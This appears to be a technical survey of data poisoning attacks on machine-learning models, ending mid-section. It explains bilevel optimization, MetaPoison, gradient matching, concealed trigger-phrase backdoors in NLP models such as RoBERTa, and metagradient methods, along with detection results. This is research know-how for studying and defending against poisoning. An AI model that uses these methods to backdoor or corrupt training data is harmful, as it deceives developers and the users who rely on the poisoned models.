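# Optimized and heuristic data poisoning at foundation-model scale

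## What it means to optimize a poison, and why scale makes it hard

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, dates the earliest cases to 2006, in computer security. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators, are more exposed to this attack because their developers train them on more web data than anyone can check.

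In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, to tell one handwritten digit from another using 100 images. They then added a single image to the training set. In one run, it began as a copy of a 7 with the false label "1", and an algorithm altered its pixels step by step, each time in the direction that most increased the classifier's loss on a separate set of images. The lower part of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1. In the runs the paper shows, the added image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%, although results varied widely over repeated random draws of the training data.

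The mislabeled copy at the start of that process is a heuristic poison, which the attacker makes by a fixed recipe without using a model. The image at the end is an optimized poison, which the attacker computes to maximize its effect on the trained model. Because each run starts from the mislabeled copy, Biggio and colleagues could compare the two, and the optimized poison did far more damage.

Attackers may want different things from a poisoned model. An indiscriminate attack raises the model's overall error, as with the digits. A targeted attack changes the output for particular inputs chosen in advance and leaves other outputs unchanged. A backdoor attack ties the change to a trigger, such as a small patch in an image or a phrase in a text, and the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

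### Where training data enters a foundation model

The digit classifier was trained once, on one dataset, but a large language model is trained in several stages. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats each stage as a separate opening for an attacker. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, much of it scraped from the web. An attacker can poison this data by publishing pages or by editing an online encyclopedia before the crawler arrives. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the pretrained model further on a smaller dataset, for instance of legal or medical text, or of instructions paired with good responses. The attacker must get examples into that dataset. In preference training, people choose the best of several answers and the developer adjusts the model toward their choices, usually by reinforcement learning from human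 feedback. A dishonest annotator can poison those judgments.

The order of the training stages matters to the attacker. A poison in the pretraining corpus is mixed with the largest amount of clean data and must then survive every later stage, while a poison in the preference data acts on a nearly finished model.

### The bilevel problem

Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, write the attacker's task as one optimization nested inside another. With slightly different letters:

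$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \; L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta^*(P)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(P) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; L_{\text{train}}(D \cup P;\ \theta)$$

$D$ is the clean training data, which the attacker cannot change, and $P$ is the set of poisoned examples. $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of poisons the attacker may use, which might include only images that differ imperceptibly from real ones. The victim fits the model's parameters $\theta$ by minimizing the loss $L_{\text{train}}$ on the combined data $D \cup P$. The trained parameters, $\theta^*(P)$, depend on $P$. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's loss, which is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants.

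Only $L_{\text{adv}}$ changes with the attacker's goal. For an indiscriminate attack, it is the negative of the model's loss on clean test data. For a targeted attack, it is the loss on the chosen input, with the attacker's preferred answer treated as correct. For a backdoor attack, it is the sum of two terms, one for inputs that carry the trigger and one that keeps the model accurate on ordinary inputs.

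Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem, since the objective of one optimization depends on the outcome of another. In practice it becomes two nested loops. The inner loop trains a model on the current poisons. The outer loop uses the trained model to change the poisons so as to lower $L_{\text{adv}}$, then starts the inner loop again.

To change the poisons intelligently, the attacker needs a gradient: the direction in which a small change to $P$ lowers $L_{\text{adv}}$ fastest. The poisons affect $L_{\text{adv}}$ only by way of the trained parameters, so the chain rule gives

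$$\nabla_P L_{\text{adv}} = \left(\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial P}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}$$

The right-hand factor is routine to compute, since it measures how the attacker's loss responds to the parameters of a finished model. The left-hand factor is hard because it describes how the outcome of an entire training run would shift if one pixel of one poison changed.

### Why a support vector machine permits an exact answer

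For a support vector machine, training is a convex problem: the loss surface has no false bottoms, so any point where the slope vanishes is a best solution. The attacker can therefore replace the whole training process with an equation, the condition that the slope at $\theta^*$ is zero. That condition must go on holding as the poison changes. For a smooth convex loss, differentiating it gives a linear system, and Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, show the solution that earlier attacks relied on:

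$$\nabla_P L_{\text{adv}} = -\,(\nabla_P \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}})\,(\nabla^2_\theta L_{\text{train}})^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}$$

The middle term is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Biggio and colleagues derived the version for support vector machines. Their formula holds only while no training example changes its role in determining the decision boundary, so they took small steps and recomputed the classifier after each one.

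The attacker solves only the inner problem exactly here. The outer problem is still non-convex, even for the digits, so the attack finds a good local maximum of the error, but a better poison may exist.

The inner problem is also harder with a deep network. Its training loss is not convex, so a slope of zero no longer identifies a unique or best solution, and developers stop training well before the slope reaches zero. The Hessian of a model with $p$ parameters has $p^2$ entries, or $10^{18}$ for one billion parameters, and inverting it takes time proportional to $p^3$. Numerical methods can avoid building the matrix, but Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that these methods still require the victim's training to reach its optimum with high accuracy. If it does not, the gradient may be too imprecise to use.

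They got around this by dropping the equation and treating training as a long calculation. Gradient descent is a sequence of $T$ small updates, each a differentiable function of the one before, so an attacker can backpropagate through the sequence to the poisons. The inner loop no longer has to converge. In their main experiments, on small classifiers, 60 to 200 updates were enough. The gradient of a trained model's behavior with respect to its training setup, including the data, is now called the metagradient.

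### What stands in the way at scale

The most obvious obstacle is compute. Every outer step changes the poisons, which changes the trained model. An attacker who follows the formula exactly must therefore train a model at every step, so a thousand outer steps take at least a thousand times the compute of the victim's single training run. Attackers reduce this by shortening the inner loop and by working on a proxy model, a smaller model of their own that stands in for the victim's. Even so, Goldblum and colleagues note that *MetaPoison* (2020), an attack on image classifiers that simulates a fixed number of training updates instead of a whole run, needs numerous GPUs to run efficiently.

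Backpropagating through training also takes a lot of memory. It requires the parameters from every update, because a poison's effect depends on what the model had learned by then. One billion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 gigabytes per saved state, or 20 terabytes over 10,000 updates. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided storing every state by running gradient descent in reverse to recover each earlier state from the later one. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduces REPLAY, an algorithm that computes exact metagradients for models with billions of parameters over thousands of training steps.

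Better algorithms remove both of these obstacles for anyone who can pay for enough hardware, but they do less to ensure that the gradient is useful. Even an exact gradient helps little if the trained model responds erratically to small changes in its data. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* addresses this with "metasmooth" training routines, which make the response regular enough for the gradient to guide optimization. An attacker can use such a routine to train a proxy model, but the victim decides how the target model is trained.

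Poisons are harder to optimize in text than in images because a word can't be changed slightly, the way a pixel can be made 1% brighter. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a gradient step leads to a point between tokens that corresponds to no text. Rounding to the nearest real token may cancel the gain. Biggio and colleagues raised a similar objection to earlier attacks on classifiers, which computed the ideal poison in a model's internal feature space. They argued that an attacker has to supply an actual input and has no practical access to that space. The attacker can't test every possible passage either, since a passage of 100 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{470}$ possible versions. A larger budget lets the attacker test more candidates, but still only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

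The attacker also does not know how the victim will train. *MetaPoison* identifies two sources of randomness when the victim trains from scratch: the network's random starting values and the random path that training takes from them. A real attacker may also not know the victim's architecture, its settings or the rest of its data. Muñoz-González and colleagues measured how well poisons work when the attacker guesses the wrong model. Poisons optimized on one linear classifier did nearly the same damage to another linear classifier and less to a small neural network, while poisons optimized on the neural network had much less effect on the linear classifiers. Optimizing against many different proxy models at once takes more compute but makes the poisons less dependent on any single guess. The attacker still does not know the victim's training recipe, and a poison that has to work on many models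 may work less well on the victim's.

Training that follows the poisoned stage also makes a poison harder to optimize. The formula evaluates $L_{\text{adv}}$ at the parameters that the poisoned stage produces, but users interact with a model that has since trained on other data. Zhao and colleagues report that the effect of one family of image poisons gradually wears off when the victim retrains the model on new clean data. An attacker can simulate a later stage in the inner loop, but this takes more compute and requires another guess about what the developer will do, which extra compute cannot make more accurate.

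In 2022, Cinà and colleagues wrote that finding "scalable, effective, and practical" indiscriminate attacks on deep networks was still an open problem. The attacks that then worked on such networks required control of a large part of the training set, which they considered unrealistic for data gathered from many sources. For targeted attacks, they reported that gradient matching had succeeded even on large image datasets. This method chooses poisons whose training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the attacker's goal. Their assessment of indiscriminate attacks predates REPLAY, and *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* applies its gradients to poisoning that degrades accuracy, among other uses.

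### Heuristic poisons, and what optimization could add

Many published attacks do not optimize the poison at all. BadNets, the standard image backdoor from 2017, stamps a small pattern on some training images and changes their labels to a class the attacker chooses. Goldblum and colleagues describe an older attack on the spam filter SpamBayes that fills spam messages with words from legitimate mail, so that the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail. Neither attack requires training runs, stored states or a gradient through text. Because the attacker does not fit the poison to a proxy model, a badly chosen proxy cannot make the attack fail, though later training still can.

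Some poisons are hard to classify as either optimized or heuristic. In a feature collision, the attacker adjusts an image until an existing network represents it almost exactly as it represents the target image. Cinà and colleagues call this a heuristic strategy because it avoids solving the bilevel problem. But the attacker still optimizes the image against a model, so it counts as an optimized poison for questions of compute and detection.

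Optimization makes an attack stronger only in some cases. On ten-class digit recognition, Muñoz-González and colleagues almost doubled the classification error with optimized poisons making up less than 6% of the data, while random label flips raised it much less. Yet Cinà and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that a simple heuristic achieves notable results against linear classifiers with less computation. Where a fixed recipe already has a high attack success rate, meaning that the wanted behavior appears on most of the test inputs, a stronger attack adds little, and the reasons to optimize are not about strength.

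One benefit of optimizing a poison is that the attack can need fewer poisoned examples. TrojanNN and LatentBackdoor, two backdoor attacks on image models, achieve this with triggers designed to strongly activate selected internal neurons. An attacker who can place only a few examples would value that more than a gain of a few percentage points in success rate.

Optimization can also hide the purpose of a poison. A heuristic backdoor usually places the trigger next to the output the attacker wants, where a reader or a text search can find it. A clean-label poison is a correctly labeled image with a perturbation too faint to notice, and nothing in it shows the error it will cause. Gradient matching makes this possible because the poison only has to push the model's parameters in the direction that produces the error. In principle, a model could also learn to produce a sentence from a document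 that never contains it.

An attacker who knows how the victim screens data can include the screen in the optimization problem, either as a restriction on $\mathcal{C}$ or as a penalty in $L_{\text{adv}}$. Cinà and colleagues describe an attack that keeps its poisons close to one another so that a detector looking for isolated outliers misses them. The attacker can also account for later training. LatentBackdoor's trigger, for example, is designed to keep working after the victim fine-tunes the last layers of the network on clean data.

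The evidence for these advantages comes mostly from image classifiers. In that setting, the attacker can use gradients to adjust individual pixels, and the poison has to survive only the fine-tuning of a few final layers, which is much easier than surviving a language model's instruction and preference training.

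## Optimized poisons for small networks

Before 2020, the leading clean-label attack on deep networks was feature collision. It works when the victim only fine-tunes the network the attacker used, but fails when the victim trains from scratch, because a new network learns different internal features. Three papers published in 2020 instead attacked deep networks by approximating the bilevel problem. The papers used models that are small by current standards, and later researchers have tried to scale up their methods.

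### MetaPoison: looking two updates ahead

*MetaPoison* is an attack on models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small color training photographs in ten classes. To make the trained model label one particular test photograph of a bird as a dog, for instance, the attacker alters some of the dog photographs in the training set without changing their labels. Apart from a slight color shift, no pixel value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

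To avoid differentiating through the victim's whole training run, the attacker looks only two updates ahead. In the notation of the previous section, with $\theta_0$ as the current parameters of a proxy model:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(D \cup P;\ \theta_0)$$

$$\theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(D \cup P;\ \theta_1)$$

$$P \leftarrow P - \beta \nabla_P L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$$

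Here $\alpha$ is the model's learning rate and $\beta$ sets how far the poisons move. The poisons influence $\theta_2$ directly, by contributing to the second update, and indirectly, by shifting $\theta_1$, where that update begins. Backpropagating through both updates sums these effects and shows how to change each pixel to lower the attacker's loss two updates later.

Poisons computed on a single model overfit to its parameters at that moment. The attacker therefore keeps 24 proxy models at different stages of training, from untrained to 23 epochs old (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and repeats four steps:

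1. Copy each model and train the copy for two updates on data that includes the poisons.
2. Measure the attacker's loss on each copy and average the 24 results.
3. Backpropagate from that average to the pixels, adjust the poisons, and cut back any change that exceeds the limits.
4. Discard the copies, train each original model for one more epoch on clean data, and restart from new random parameters any model that has reached the end of its schedule.

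The poisons are finished after 60 repetitions. Using models at different stages of training makes the poisons work whenever the victim encounters them during its own training, and restarting the models makes the poisons work from many random starting points.

*MetaPoison* uses two updates to approximate a full training run. It cites a theoretical result that the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially with the number of updates, and argues that an exact gradient through one long run would fit the poisons to that run's random choices. In its experiments, one update gave clearly weaker poisons, but anything from two to nine worked about equally well. The number of models mattered much more. Poisons made with one model were ineffective, and the gains leveled off at around 24. The restarts raised the success rate from 51% to 60%. Later work on exact metagradients instead differentiates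 through the entire run.

With 500 poisons, or 1% of the training set, the attack succeeded 40–90% of the time against victims trained from scratch, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. Feature collision never succeeded in the same setting. Against victims that were only fine-tuned, about 25 poisons were enough for a 100% success rate. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the attack also succeeded more than 15% of the time on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose customers can't see the architecture or training procedure. The attack was weak when used indiscriminately, adding only a few percentage points of error.

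### What MetaPoison costs

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, counted the cost in epochs of ordinary training. Each model takes two unrolled updates and one clean update per repetition, which makes three. Backpropagating through the unrolled updates doubles the work. With 60 repetitions and 24 models, the total is

$$3 \times 2 \times 60 \times 24 = 8{,}640 \text{ epochs.}$$

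A single update counts as an epoch here because, in practice, the attacker repeats it batch by batch until it has covered the whole dataset. The attacker must also train the 24 models to their different starting points, which range from 0 to 23 epochs. Geiping and colleagues give 253 epochs for this training and 8,893 for the whole attack, but the correct figures are 276 and 8,916. By either total, the attack takes more than 40 times as much computation as training the victim model, which takes 200 epochs in *MetaPoison*.

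*MetaPoison* gives a lower figure, 5,760 forward and backward passes per poison, which excludes the clean updates and the initial training. It also reports that making 500 poisons took about six hours on one graphics processor (GPU). That is practical for CIFAR-10 and a six-layer network. But the computation needed grows with the victim's dataset, even if the number of poisons stays the same, because every repetition also passes over all the clean data.

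### Gradient matching

An attacker under no restrictions could just add the target image to the training set with the wrong label. When the victim trained on it, the resulting gradient would push the model toward the desired error. Geiping and colleagues looked for correctly labeled images that supply the same push. Let $g_{\text{adv}}$ be the gradient that the mislabeled target would produce, and let $g_P$ be the sum of the gradients that the poisons produce with their correct labels. The attacker minimizes

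$$\mathcal{B}(P, \theta) = 1 - \frac{\langle g_{\text{adv}},\ g_P \rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{adv}} \rVert \, \lVert g_P \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The formula ignores the gradients' lengths because they vary so much during training that no fixed set of poisons could match them throughout. Matching length as well as direction lowered the success rate from 91% to 61% on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, but worked better on very thin networks.

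A first-order approximation shows why direction is what counts. If the victim takes a small step of size $\alpha$ along its training gradient $g$, the attacker's loss changes as follows:

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \alpha g) \approx L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \alpha \langle g_{\text{adv}},\ g \rangle$$

Whenever the angle between $g$ and $g_{\text{adv}}$ is less than 90 degrees, ordinary training also lowers the attacker's loss. Geiping and colleagues prove that if this alignment persists and the steps are small enough, training approaches a point where the attacker's loss has zero slope. The proof does not guarantee that the target ends up misclassified. Persistent alignment is also a strong assumption, because the attacker aligns the gradients at one setting of the parameters, while the victim passes through thousands of others during training. The evidence for it is empirical. Geiping and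 colleagues tracked alignment during training and found that it was positive at first for both clean and poisoned models, then turned negative for the clean model and stayed positive for the poisoned one.

Gradient matching avoids unrolling by keeping the parameters fixed at those of one clean, fully trained network, so the attacker has no sequence of updates to differentiate and no intermediate states to store. Each step needs only the derivative of the poisons' gradient with respect to their pixels. The calculation does not use the clean training images, so the amount of computation depends on the number of poisons, and the attacker does not need to know the rest of the dataset. Geiping and colleagues used part of the saved computation for restarts, running 250 optimization steps from each of eight random starting points and keeping the set of poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

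The poisons also have to work when the victim uses data augmentation, the routine practice of randomly shifting and flipping training images. Poisons optimized without augmentation succeeded every time against victims that did not use it, but only 32.5% of the time against victims that did. When Geiping and colleagues also applied random shifts and flips while optimizing the poisons, the success rate against victims that used augmentation rose to 91%.

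On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data poisoned and pixel changes of up to 16, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time against ResNet-18. *MetaPoison* reached 42.5%, and two feature-space attacks stayed below 4%. Gradient matching thus outperformed MetaPoison with less compute, though MetaPoison's settings had been chosen for a smaller pixel limit combined with a color shift.

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) made a stricter comparison by retesting published attacks under the same conditions. Reported success rates depended heavily on convenient choices of architecture and training method. When the victim trained in a more standard way with data augmentation, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51%, and that of a related attack fell from 88% to 19%. On the paper's benchmark for training from scratch, which limits pixel changes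 to 8, four older attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time on any architecture. Gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18, the architecture used to make the poisons, and 8% of the time on VGG11, a different design. Making the poisons with six proxy models of three designs raised the VGG11 figure to 35%. An attacker who does not know the victim's architecture can thus regain much of the lost success rate by training more proxies.

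### What "industrial scale" meant

The phrase "industrial scale data poisoning" in the paper's full title refers to ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The victim models were standard image classifiers, from MobileNet-v2, with about 3.5 million parameters, to VGG-16, with about 138 million. Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 GPU-days to poison ImageNet for a ResNet-18. Gradient matching needed less than four GPU-hours, at least 3,000 times less. The attacker did not have to train a classifier, since pretrained ones were free to download.

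The attack succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, with 0.05% of ImageNet poisoned and pixel changes of up to 8. Each such figure comes from about ten trained models, so it is approximate. Against Cloud AutoML, with 0.1% poisoned and a looser pixel limit of 32, the wrong label ranked first in one run out of five and in the top five in all of them.

These percentages understate how much of a class the attacker alters. All the poisons come from the class that the attacker wants the model to assign to the target, and in a dataset with 1,000 classes, one class makes up about 0.1% of the images. A budget of 0.1% therefore means altering nearly every training image in that class, and 0.05% means altering about half. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 1% is a tenth of a class. Schwarzschild and colleagues raise a related objection to poisoning rates, which is that success at the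 same percentage can still depend strongly on the size of the dataset.

The attack also becomes less effective as the number of target images grows. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the success rate fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four. With 4% poisoned and 16 targets, it was 18%. The targets were random images with little in common, so each required a different change to the model. Inputs in a backdoor attack do share a trigger, but these experiments do not measure how much that helps.

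Even attacks on a single target vary widely in success. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching to try to make models misclassify each of 100 CIFAR-10 airplane photographs as each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 79%. The attack worked on all eight models they trained for 59% of the 900 combinations of photograph and class, but it worked less than 40% of the time for 17% of them. Images that clean models classified correctly and consistently throughout training tended to be the hardest to poison.

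Geiping and colleagues also tested whether a defender could find the poisons. They poisoned 2,000 of the 5,000 images in a class and deleted the 500 that looked most like outliers. On average this removed 248 poisons, compared with 200 for random deletion. Adding noise to the victim's gradients, a technique from differential privacy, weakened the attack, but enough noise to push its success rate below 15% also lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025), however, reports a statistical test that detected the attack on CIFAR-10 while discarding little good data. In that experiment, the test compared the labels supported by the training data before and after poisoning, so it had access to a clean version of the data.

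Researchers still use gradient matching to test defenses. *SAGE* (2026), a method for cleaning poisoned training data, was tested against it and other attacks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Other researchers have since applied the gradient-matching objective to language-model pretraining text.

### Concealed poisons in text

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) wanted to turn an ordinary phrase, such as a film title, into a trigger, so that users would unknowingly set off the backdoor by mentioning the film. They required that the poisons share no tokens with the trigger phrase, to keep a defender from finding them by searching for the title.

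They called the bilevel problem "intractable", so their method looks ahead one training update, compared with two in MetaPoison. It averages the gradient over different batches of training data and over several models with different random initializations and amounts of training. When the learning rate is small, following the one-step gradient mainly increases the dot product between $g_{\text{adv}}$ and the poison's gradient, so the method is closely related to gradient matching.

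Because text is discrete, Wallace and colleagues used this gradient only to draw up a shortlist. A language model represents each token $v$ as a vector $e_v$, its embedding. For position $i$ in the poison, they scored every token in the vocabulary by

$$s(v) = e_v^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_i} L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1)$$

where $\theta_1$ is the model after the one-step update. A low score predicts that putting $v$ in that position will reduce the attacker's loss. The prediction is linear and can be wrong for a change as large as a whole word, so they tried each of the 50 lowest-scoring tokens in turn, recomputed the loss and kept the best. The search began with sentences that contained the trigger phrase and went on until it had replaced every token of the phrase.

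They tested the attack on three tasks and compared it with heuristic poisons that simply contain the phrase:

| Attacker's aim | Victim's training | Heuristic poisons | Optimized poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify negative film reviews as positive | Fine-tuning of RoBERTa Base on 67,439 examples | 100% success with 50 poisons | 49% with 50 poisons, for a film title |
| Generate negative text about a phone | Fine-tuning of a small language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments | Effect begins at 50 poisons | Nearly 20% of outputs negative with 150 poisons |
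| Mistranslate a drink's name from German | Training from scratch on 160,239 sentence pairs | 100% with more than 30 poisons | Over 40% with up to 150 poisons |

In the attacks by Wallace and colleagues, the attacker knew the target model's architecture, but the poisons had to work without knowledge of its parameters. The largest target whose size is widely known, RoBERTa Base, has about 125 million parameters. In the review task, poisoning lowered accuracy on ordinary examples by at most 0.1 percentage points. For translation, the poisons could still contain one word of the trigger phrase, and the largest sets of poisons included repeats.

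Optimization helped conceal the poisons but did not make the attacks stronger. In both tasks with directly comparable figures, the heuristic poisons succeeded at least twice as often, and they needed no gradients. The concealment was also incomplete, because the optimized sentences often read as broken English. Wallace and colleagues ranked 6,970 training examples by how improbable they were under GPT-2, a small language model. Reading the top 622 would uncover 18 of the 50 poisons, about four times as many as reading 622 at random. Someone who already knew the trigger could do better by checking which examples had representations in the model similar to those of the misclassified inputs, but finding 42 of the 50 still meant reading 1,555 examples. Stopping training early also weakened the attack but reduced accuracy somewhat, and a defender who does not know about the attack cannot tell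 when to stop.

### A cheap heuristic for linear classifiers

Optimizing through training may be unnecessary against a simpler model, even when the attacker cares only about damage. *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) studied indiscriminate attacks on two linear classifiers, the support vector machine and logistic regression. The hammer in the title is bilevel optimization, and the nut is the linear classifier.

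Their heuristic places each poison where examples of one class are most densely packed and gives it the label of another class. A linear classifier's straight boundary cannot isolate mislabeled points in the middle of a class, so training on them shifts the boundary and causes the classifier to mislabel good examples. To find a dense region, the attacker estimates how likely each candidate image is under the class distribution and increases that likelihood step by step. The attacker also builds each poison as a weighted mix of real images from the class, so for handwritten digits the attacker adjusts 15 weights instead of 784 pixels. The result counts as a heuristic poison because this optimization uses only the data and never trains or queries a model.

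In their two-dimensional illustration, the bilevel solution lies far from the dense region that the heuristic selects. Yet on pairs of classes from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, the heuristic reduced accuracy about as much as the bilevel attacks, and sometimes more when the classifier was only lightly regularized. It was also much faster. It generated 100 digit poisons in about 11 seconds, while the bilevel attack on support vector machines took roughly two to three minutes. For logistic regression on CIFAR-10, with light or strong regularization, the bilevel attack took about 1.8 to 5 hours and the heuristic took less than 10 seconds.

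The finding applies to a narrow setting. The training sets held 300 or 400 images, and poisons made up 20% of the data in the timed attacks, far more than an outsider could control in a web-scale corpus. The attacks aimed only to raise overall error, and Cinà and colleagues left non-linear models to future work. Even among linear models, *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) found that the damage from the strongest attacks varied drastically across datasets, largely because of properties of the data. A deep network can also memorize a mislabeled point without moving its boundary elsewhere, so the reason the heuristic works on linear models may not apply to it. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) pursued the same goal against neural networks but returned to optimization, using second-order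 gradient information to generate tens of thousands of poisons together.

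## Exact gradients through a whole training run

MetaPoison and gradient matching are computationally feasible because the attacker replaces the victim's training with something much shorter. MetaPoison uses two updates, and gradient matching uses one trained network. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al.) instead differentiates through the updates of a real training run without storing every intermediate state.

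They treat training as a function $\mathcal{A}$ that takes a training setup $z$ and returns a trained model, which a second function $\phi$ then scores. In this notation, the metagradient is

$$\nabla_z f(z), \qquad f(z) = \phi(\mathcal{A}(z))$$

The setup can include learning rates, the weight given to each training example, or the pixels of poisoned images. If $z$ is the set of poisons and $\phi$ is the attacker's loss, the metagradient is the outer-loop gradient of the bilevel problem. Metagradient descent computes this gradient, adjusts $z$, retrains the model and repeats.

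An attacker who alters 1,000 CIFAR-10 images controls about three million pixel values. Testing each value separately would take three million training runs for one outer step. A metagradient covers all of them in a single backward pass through training, and the compute this takes hardly depends on how many examples the attacker controls.

Muñoz-González and colleagues had already backpropagated through the training of small classifiers. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier methods of this kind had not scaled to large models and were numerically unstable.

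### Differentiating one update at a time

Automatic differentiation software records every intermediate value of a calculation and then works backward through the record. Applied directly to a training run, it would have to store the output of every layer for every example at every update. The stored values from one update of a large model can fill a GPU's memory, and a training run has thousands of updates.

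Step-wise differentiation takes advantage of the repetition in training. Let $s_t$ be the state after $t$ updates, meaning the model's parameters and whatever the optimizer remembers from earlier gradients. Each update is a function $s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, z)$. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, a method for predicting how training examples affect a model, write out the backward calculation. In slightly simplified notation, it starts from $\Delta_T = \nabla \phi(s_T)$ and repeats two operations for $t = T-1, \dots, 0$:

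$$\beta_t = \left(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top} \Delta_{t+1}, \qquad \Delta_t = \left(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}\right)^{\!\top} \Delta_{t+1}$$

$\Delta_t$ is the sensitivity of the final score to a small change in the state at step $t$. $\beta_t$ is the part of the setup's influence that enters through update $t$, so a poisoned image contributes each time it appears in a batch. The metagradient is the sum of the $\beta_t$ over all steps.

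The software now needs the intermediate values of only one update at a time. But it processes the states in the reverse of the order in which training produces them. The simplest solution is to save all $T$ states, but for a large model that is still far too much data.

### REPLAY

If training is deterministic, anyone with a saved state can recreate a later one by running training forward again. REPLAY, Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, saves a few states and recreates the others as the backward calculation reaches them. For a run of 1,000 updates with a branching factor $k$ of 10, it works like this:

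1. Train once and save every hundredth state, from 0 to 900.
2. Reload state 900 and rerun training to state 990, saving every tenth state.
3. Reload state 990 and rerun to state 999, saving every state.
4. Differentiate the last ten updates in reverse order and delete their states.
5. Reload state 980 and do the same for the ten updates before those. When the last hundred updates are finished, reload state 800 and continue back to the start.

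REPLAY holds at most about ten states at each of the three levels of spacing, so it stores about 30 states instead of 1,000. Each level's reruns add up to one pass through training, and differentiating every update takes another, for four passes in total. With $k$ states per level, a run of $T$ updates requires about $k \log_k(T)$ stored states and $1 + \log_k(T)$ passes. A larger $k$ uses more storage and less recomputation.

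Differentiating through training takes more compute than ordinary training because every update already contains a gradient, so differentiating the update means backpropagating through a backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues list this extra compute among their limitations. They also have to compute in 32-bit precision and do without FlashAttention, the fast attention routine that developers normally use to train language models. Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that one metagradient takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one Nvidia A100 GPU for their CIFAR-10 classifier.

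### Why an exact gradient may be useless

A gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, but an attacker has to make larger ones. In a long training run, a slight change to one image alters the next update, which alters the gradients after it, and the final loss can end up higher or lower almost at random. Even an exact gradient may therefore point the wrong way a short distance from where it was computed.

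Ilyas and Engstrom illustrate the problem by giving one training example slightly more weight. Let $\delta(\varepsilon)$ be the change in the model's output when the weight rises by $\varepsilon$. If training responds smoothly, $\delta(2\varepsilon)$ is close to $2\delta(\varepsilon)$. Otherwise, $\delta$ may change wildly with $\varepsilon$, and no simple formula can predict it. They warn that many standard training routines aren't smooth in this sense.

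Engstrom and colleagues call a routine metasmooth if its metagradient changes only gradually as the setup changes, and they measure this without computing any metagradients. They train three models, at setups $z$, $z + hv$ and $z + 2hv$, where $v$ is a direction of change and $h$ a small step. Let $a_i$ be the movement of parameter $i$ between the first two models and $b_i$ its movement between the last two. The score is

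$$S = \sum_i w_i \,\operatorname{sign}(a_i)\,\operatorname{sign}(b_i)$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for parameters that move further. A score of 1 means that every parameter kept moving in the same direction. A score near 0 means that the first step gave almost no information about the second. The developer can then vary the training routine, for example by widening the network or moving its normalization layers, and keep a version that scores well and still learns the task.

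Some fixes are simpler. Ilyas and Engstrom add a small constant inside the square root in the Adam optimizer, because the square root's slope is infinite at zero. They also found that the response becomes smooth if they first train the model for a few hundred updates and differentiate only through the later ones. An attacker who does this gets a gradient that leaves out how poisons affect those first updates.

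### Poisoning CIFAR-10

Engstrom and colleagues tested the method on an indiscriminate attack. The attacker knows the training data and procedure and may alter 1,000 of the 40,000 training images, or 2.5%. The altered images must have valid pixel values but need not resemble the originals, a much looser limit than the one on clean-label poisons. In each outer step, they trained a small image classifier on the current poisons, measured its loss on held-out images, and used the metagradient to change the poisons' pixels in the direction that raised this loss.

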